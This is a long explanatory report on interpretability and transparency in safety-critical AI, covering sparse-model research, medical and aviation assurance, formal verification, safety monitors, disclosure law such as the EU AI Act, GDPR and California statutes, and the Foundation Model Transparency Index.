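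In the comparison at equal pretraining loss, the more readable model needed more computing to reach that loss. When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed, including the zeros, making a model sparser improved its circuits but worsened its predictions. When they instead fixed the number of nonzero weights and made the network larger, both improved, because training had more places to put the useful connections. Researchers can recover the lost capability with a bigger network, but this takes a great deal of computing, because the training program still calculates an update for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero. Gao and colleagues call sparse models "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

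They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large language models have billions. One possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their layers, and interpret the sparse model instead. Early results are promising, but the sparse model may not faithfully represent the ordinary one.

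*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes several other ways researchers have built interpretability into language models. Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what every part does, but the transformer learns nothing from data. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed the calculation inside each neuron, and more neurons then responded to just one concept each, with no loss in the quality of text predictions. Drori (2026) attached an ordinary output layer to a sparse core, which recovered some of the capability lost to full sparsity.

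Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wanted to know whether people can understand single weights in such models without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those places, such as "after verbs of speaking", as a small program. To test a description, they restored the weight only in the places it picked out. If the description was good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover very little. They also rejected any description that covered more than half of the text.

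| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Gao's sparse model looks about three times as interpretable as Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, under the looser test, and almost 40 times as interpretable under the stricter one. Sparse training helps by either measure, but even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. A description that passes identifies only the cases in which a weight matters. To learn what the weight contributes in those cases, a researcher would still have to trace its connections to the rest of the network.

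## How should accuracy and transparency be weighed in safety-critical systems?

On tabular data, interpretable models often predict as well as opaque ones, and a hospital can then choose an interpretable model without losing accuracy. The choice is harder for tasks such as reading scans, where the most accurate models are usually neural networks that nobody can follow. A mistake there can kill a patient, and people disagree about whether that makes accuracy or transparency more important.

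### The dispute in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should use whichever system proves more accurate in careful testing, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm when people accept it in place of a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they thought it would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is simpler will miss more diagnoses. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that they bring some benefit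 in return.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion by looking at the explanations themselves. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make a decision about an individual patient more trustworthy or less biased. They prefer rigorous validation, which means testing a model thoroughly on patients both from the hospitals that supplied its training data and from elsewhere.

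Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue instead for models that people can understand directly, though they agree that post-hoc explanations are weak. If software highlights part of a breast scan to explain a high-risk result, a doctor who disagrees with the result learns which area influenced it but gets no new reason to accept it. They argue that patients benefit from a model's accuracy only through what doctors do with its output. Doctors may ignore a system they cannot understand, and its extra accuracy is then wasted. Some doctors also want less from a model than its designers assume. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge, and did not need it to be very accurate.

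Readable models can also reveal faults that tests on past records miss, such as the pneumonia model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. London replies that the mistake would have been to use this rule for a decision nobody had tested it for. That is true, but such a test would have meant sending some asthmatic patients home, a risk that reading the model avoided.

The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a different scanner, so a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence that it will work in another. London proposes testing models on data from many places, comparing them with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and continuing to check them in use. Because these trials measure what happens when doctors use the model, they would also pick up the human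 reactions that Hatherley and colleagues worry about. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both need to know how doctors and models perform together.

### How many patients each model misses

Suppose 10,000 patients have a disease, and a hospital must choose between two models. The figures are invented.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model misses | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
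| Misses that doctors catch | 20 (one tenth) | 120 (four tenths) |
| Patients still missed | **180** | **180** |

If a model misses a share m of ill patients and doctors catch a share c of those misses, the share still missed is m × (1 − c). The readable model misses 50% more patients than the opaque one, and the doctors' checking exactly offsets the difference. If they caught only 30% of the readable model's misses, 210 patients would go undiagnosed, and the hospital should choose the opaque model. If they caught half, 150 would go undiagnosed.

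Doctors can also overrule a model when it is right. The readable model correctly identifies 9,700 patients. If its explanations led doctors to reject 1 in 100 of these results, another 97 patients would go undiagnosed, which would cancel most of the gain from checking.

The hospital could also improve its checks without explaining the model's output, for example by having a second doctor read every scan before seeing that output. If that doctor caught 40% of the opaque model's misses, only 120 patients would remain undiagnosed. So anyone arguing for the readable model has to show that reading it helps people catch errors they would miss if they just looked at the patient again.

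### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Doctors often fail to catch a model's errors when the model gives no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong, so the results may not apply to a real system with a different error rate.

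A doctor's ability to catch a model's errors also depends on how well the doctor would do alone. In an experiment with 228 physicians, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that those working without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1 per cent of complex cases. When a doctor is wrong about half the time, disagreement with a model is weak evidence that the model has made a mistake.

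In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

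There were 48 cases in which the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. How often the physicians kept their own answer depended heavily on what they thought of the sources:

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

The physicians were right to give the sources some weight, because CORA was correct on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most physicians saw support for its answer and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But doing so misled them in the cases where a source seemed to support a mistake. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so those 23 cases may have been harder. Every physician saw sources, so we don't know how they would have done with CORA's answers alone. A citation offers a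 justification for an answer but doesn't reveal how the model produced it.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a model's explanation separately from that of its estimate. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images in three stages, with 65 images at each stage. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed similar parts of images from the model's training data.

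| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate clearly helped the clinicians. The further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and neither their age nor their experience predicted which ones. On this task, the clinicians would have made smaller errors by copying the model every time. But they do not normally estimate age by eye, and they might be better at checking a model on work they do every day.

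Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and reports that a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations don't account for that fall, because Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found in the original 2023 study that the same biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations. The explanations may have helped very slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

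More encouragingly, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The type of explanation may matter, but the evidence conflicts. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations based on examples or medical concepts improved doctors' performance in several of them. Methods that highlight parts of an image more often improved only doctors' opinions of the system. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with those based on typical examples.

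The effect of an explanation also depends on who receives it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues gave explanations of skin diagnoses to members of the public and to primary care doctors. The explanations made the public more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

These experiments give no good reason to expect that adding an explanation will raise the share of errors doctors catch from one tenth to four tenths. An explanation helps a doctor catch errors only if it looks less convincing when the model is wrong, and many do not. Most of these studies tested explanations shown beside an output, though, and few tested models that people can read in full. Engineers can study a readable model before anyone uses it on patients. If they fixed a fault that caused 100 of the readable model's 300 misses,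 it would miss 200 patients, as many as the opaque model, even if doctors still caught no more than a tenth of its errors. The chance to fix faults before use seems a better reason to want a readable model than the hope that a busy doctor will spot its mistakes one at a time.

### What testing alone can establish

London's approach depends on tests that can measure the errors that matter. Such tests are often practical for a diagnostic model. In a test on 10,000 ill patients, a model that misses 2 per cent will miss about 200, one that misses 3 per cent will miss about 300, and chance will usually change either figure by only about 15. Tests are much less useful when even one failure is unacceptable.

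The calculation for a model that passes 1,000 test cases without an error also works for hours of operation. If a system fails at random at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

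Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the entire life of a type of aircraft. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how this leads to a number:

1. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years will fly about 10 million hours in total.
2. An aircraft might have ten major subsystems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, which makes 100 in all.
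3. If none of the 100 is to happen in 10 million hours, each must have a rate of about one in a billion per hour.

To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. That is 300 times the total hours that all the aircraft in Rushby's example will ever fly. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. If the software changed, engineers would also have to start the test again, unless they could show that the change didn't affect safety.

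Fixing faults as they are found can take far too long to make software reliable enough for an aircraft. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated the time needed using records of an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first few bugs. If this trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after they had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so at ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third.

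Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000. The test inputs must also occur with the same frequency as in real use, which is hard to arrange for a car or an aircraft.

This is why aviation authorities also demand evidence about how engineers designed and built the software. Under DO-178B, the guidelines Rushby discusses, software must meet 66 objectives if its failure could cause a crash and 57 if its failure would be "major". These objectives include tracing code back to written requirements and testing every part of its logic. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour does not cover software faults.

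Rushby asks how nine more objectives could make software 10,000 times safer. His answer, taken from Bev Littlewood, is that the extra work makes it more likely that the software has no faults at all. If there is a 99.9 per cent chance that a program has no faults, its chance of failing on any given occasion is at most 0.1 per cent, however few tests anyone has run. But the probability that a program has no faults is an expert's judgement, and no experiment can measure it directly.

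This kind of evidence is much harder to produce for a learned model. An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but an individual weight in a neural network doesn't correspond to any requirement. Testing every line of the code that runs the network would not help either, because the same few lines run for every input.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have begun to replace the missing evidence about code with evidence about data and training. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed standards for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that the requirements would be stricter for systems with more authority and a greater effect on safety. A tool that suggests a route to a pilot would face lighter requirements than one that flies the aircraft. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence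 Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. It therefore wants evidence of how developers collected, selected and labelled their data, and tests of whether the model copes with unusual inputs. Developers also have to declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that it is safe within them. EASA also requires transparency, which means giving users, companies and authorities the information each of them needs, but it does not ask for full transparency.

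The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a roadmap in July 2024 that separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The roadmap creates no duties for manufacturers. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that engineers can establish the safety of a learned system during design and validation. If the system kept learning, that evidence would go out of date. The FAA wants to gain experience first with experimental aircraft and small drones, where a failure endangers fewer people. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

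The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is closer to London's position. It wants evidence that a device is safe and effective for a stated purpose, and it has cleared many image-reading models that no doctor can follow. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks developers to describe the model and its data, report performance for different groups of patients, and tell users about its limits. Transparency can also determine whether the FDA regulates a product at all. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

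The duties that follow an incident are mostly older than these plans, and they apply whether or not the equipment contains AI:

| Regulator | Before approval | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Evidence on data, training, robustness and operating conditions, with information suited to each user (proposed) | Companies must report serious safety events within 72 hours, then analyse them |
| FAA | Existing safety rules, with methods for learned systems still in development | Operators must notify US accident investigators immediately and preserve the flight recordings |
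| FDA | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose | Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, and investigate the cause |

The rules on incidents assume that an investigation can find a cause, as a laboratory might by examining a broken bolt. When a network misreads a scan, the manufacturer may be able to establish only that it misreads similar scans too. None of the reporting rules in the table specifies whether that is enough. In its guidelines for machine learning, EASA asks developers to build in a way to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight, which at least gives investigators some evidence.

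### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced some of the best statistical evidence about any learned system that can kill people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company found its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but that choice alone probably wouldn't explain such a large difference. Passengers have good reason to prefer such a car even if nobody can explain how its networks recognise a cyclist.

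Even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring a death rate. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human average. The injury statistics make it likely that the cars also kill fewer people, but the mileage alone could not prove it.

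An average can also hide a fault that appears only in rare conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one had no fix yet. This is consistent with the 82 per cent, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still handle roadworks badly. Since the same software drives the whole fleet, every car may make the same mistake.

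To correct such a fault, engineers have to find out what the car detected and how it responded. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should always be possible to discover why an autonomous system made a decision. He proposed that robots and driverless cars carry something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and that it should be illegal to operate them without one. The recorder would mainly serve accident investigators, and then lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield wants other people to have different kinds of transparency. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something and get an answer she can understand, while a certification agency should see technical details and test results.

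A flight recorder works well partly because investigators understand aircraft. If it shows that a control surface jammed, they know why the aircraft dived. A car's recorder might show that the software classified a row of cones as harmless, without revealing why. But engineers could still use the recording to identify which situation to test and to check whether a new version handles it correctly. Bishop argues that developers can claim a higher level of safety than testing alone would support if they correct software after each failure and if something outside the software can prevent an accident. Correcting the software depends on recognising the fault before it has caused many accidents.

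### Proving that a model stays within limits

In some systems, engineers can be certain about a few important properties of a model without understanding the rest. Suppose a small network sets the dose of an insulin pump from a patient's blood sugar, g:

dose = 2 × r(g − 6) − r(g − 10)

Here r replaces a negative number with zero, as many artificial neurons do. The engineers want to prove that the dose never exceeds 10 units while g is between 4 and 12. (The figures are invented and are not medical advice.) A quick method takes the largest possible value of each part. The first part is at most 2 × 6 = 12 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the dose is at most 12. This is true but not good enough, because the two extremes never happen together. The engineers can get a better answer by splitting the problem:

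1. If g is 10 or less, the second part is zero and the first is at most 2 × 4, so the dose is at most 8.
2. If g is between 10 and 12, both parts are active and the formula simplifies to g − 2, so the dose is at most 10.

Formal verification covers every possible input, including those that nobody tested. Each neuron can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of these individually by ruling out many at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used one on 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that gave collision-avoidance advice for drones. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. Networks that recognise pedestrians or write text are far larger, and the largest are still too large to verify.

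A proof also covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A limit of ten units of insulin might be safe for most patients but dangerous for one who has just been running. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. A proof can also rest on a faulty translation of the requirements into mathematics, and if two of the translated statements contradict each other, a program can prove anything from them. Some properties are very hard to translate. "The dose never exceeds ten units" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody can write one for "the car stops for every pedestrian" without first defining which patterns of pixels are pedestrians.

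### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also leave the complex model unproven and put a simple system beside it. Rushby describes this arrangement in aircraft, where a complicated channel does the work and a much simpler monitor watches for dangerous behaviour and starts a recovery. For a delivery robot that drives itself with a neural network, it could work like this:

1. The network chooses the robot's speed and direction.
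2. A separate monitor calculates the stopping distance many times a second. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow the robot by 5 metres per second every second, braking takes 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds another 2 metres.
3. If the nearest obstacle ahead is 12 metres away or less, the monitor ignores the network and brakes.

An inspector can check the whole monitor in an afternoon, even if the network is completely opaque. The robot keeps most of the network's skill because the monitor acts only near the limit.

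Pairing a complex system with a simple monitor works better than installing several complex systems and letting them vote. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion. But experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and networks that learn from the same data would probably share errors too. Rushby's calculation for a simple monitor doesn't assume that failures are independent. He multiplies the chance that the complex system fails by the chance that the monitor contains any fault. If the network fails on 1 occasion in 10,000 and experts put the chance of a fault in the monitor at 1 in 1,000, the pair will fail on at most 1 occasion in 10 million. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time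 Systems*, extend this approach to systems that must respond within strict time limits.

The calculation covers only the dangers that the monitor can detect. The delivery robot's monitor must measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. A laser sensor can do this for a wall but may miss a glass door, and if the monitor relies on the same neural network to recognise obstacles, it will share that network's errors. The monitor also needs a safe action. A delivery robot can stop on a pavement, but a car that brakes hard on a freeway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. Engineers must also decide where to set the limit, because a monitor that is too cautious will keep interrupting a network that was driving safely, and the operator may be tempted to switch it off.

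A monitor can enforce a simple limit, such as rejecting any insulin dose above 10 units, but medical diagnosis rarely has such a limit. No short calculation can detect that a network has overlooked a tumour, since a hospital that had one would not need the network.

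## What must developers disclose beforehand and explain afterwards, and do they?

The safety rules for aircraft and medical devices each cover one industry. The European Union and California also have general laws that require disclosure from companies that develop AI or use it to make decisions about people.

| When | Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation for authorities, instructions for the organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
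| Before | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for regulators and business customers, a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Before | California's AB 2013 | A public summary of the training data | 1 January 2026 |
| Before | California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
| Before and after | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |
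| After | GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| After | EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 on paper |

### Duties before deployment

The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Its strictest disclosure rules are for high-risk systems, which include software that scores borrowers, sorts CVs or marks exams. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must write technical documentation covering the system's design, training data and tests. Regulators can read the documentation, but the public can't. Article 13 also requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to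 interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must give them instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.

None of this applies yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as lending and hiring, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law also lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified documentation form.

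A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Providers therefore still have no official standard for what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

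The rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they are capable enough to pose a systemic risk under the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lists what to document. According to *MÖVE* (2026), this includes the model's identity, training data and computing resources. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

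California's AB 2013 similarly requires a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of the system's training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. A reader may learn from it that the training data included novels or medical forums, but not how the model behaves. The law sets no penalty of its own.

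SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to cause more than 50 deaths. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may black out trade secrets but must describe what they removed and why. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes to such frameworks, gives 1 January 2026 as the date the law took effect. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

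After a critical safety incident, the law also requires developers to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential, so nobody outside the government can use them to find out why a model did something.

### Duties after a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can make a significant decision about a person by purely automated means only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, she can demand that a human look at the decision, state her view and contest the result. Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the company to give her the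 same kind of information about the logic when it collects her data, or soon after it gets the data from someone else.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap, because a bank can have an employee confirm each refusal and argue that a human decided. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap by covering decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III (except systems for critical infrastructure), even if a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the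 explanation must be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended *Article 113 entry into force and application* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it should have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the listed systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list directly. The bank's reading fits the wording a little better, and it would be fairer to banks, since their software suppliers don't yet have to give them the information they would need for an explanation.

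### A phone contract for €10 a month

The fullest ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, found that she was not creditworthy.

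CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used. The agency went to court, arguing that this information was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand where the score came from.

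She had won, but she still had no explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty, although it had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her address or date of birth
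- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. She had good reason to check it, because the score that the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit, yet according to the assessment that the phone company used, she could not pay €10 a month.

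The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", which settled the main point that scholars had disputed since 2017. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, easily understood form. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

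So a company cannot comply by sending a customer its algorithm. The lender from the earlier examples, whose rule used only income and missed payments, could explain a refusal in a few plain sentences. A lender with a large neural network could not comply by handing over the weights, even though they represent the model exactly. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the agency to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation, which the agency can give without publishing its formula.

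The Vienna court had also asked whether the agency must give CK enough information to verify its accuracy herself. The Court of Justice did not require that. She can check her own data, because the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy. The agency must also explain why its two results differed, but she would have to see much more of the calculation to know whether the explanation was true.

The court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. An Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret. The court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide the outcome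 of that weighing in advance.

This is a sensible way to treat secrecy, since a judge can compare the explanation with the formula even if CK never sees it. But more than five years passed between her first court victory and the ruling from Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract.

### What companies disclose

The best measure of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and tests; and 36 cover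 how people use it and with what effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For the six scored companies that did not, the researchers gathered public information, with some help from AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
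| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average would be about 36. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish everything the indicators cover. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top.

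Companies were most secretive about the data and computing they used for training, how people use their models, and how this use affects the economy. They published many tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Companies that release their models' weights were not always open about other things. IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release the weights of their main models, but the first two averaged 81 and the other three averaged 30.

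The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell. Part of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. The 2025 edition added companies that scored badly, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that it made several indicators harder to satisfy. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies that the index had scored in 2024 also did worse, including Meta (down 29 points) and Mistral (down 37). Stricter scoring can't explain all of it either. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy training its model had used, and in 2025 it did not.

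The index is limited evidence of transparency. Companies score higher for publishing information, but outsiders usually cannot check whether it is true. The index measures disclosure about models and companies, so it provides almost no evidence of whether a company can explain a particular output. It also predates most of the legal duties. AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect a few weeks after its publication, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates the start of enforcement for general-purpose models to the following August. A later edition could show whether these laws made a difference.

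### Who checks the explanation?

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object to how AI policy uses the word "transparency". In the older sense of the word, a government is transparent when outsiders can see its documents for themselves. In debates about AI, the word has come to mean that a company explains its system. The company decides what to reveal and how to describe it, and nobody outside can check whether the account is accurate. Busuioc and colleagues argue that this makes secrecy look legitimate, because once a company has supplied an explanation, there seems to be no need to look inside the system.

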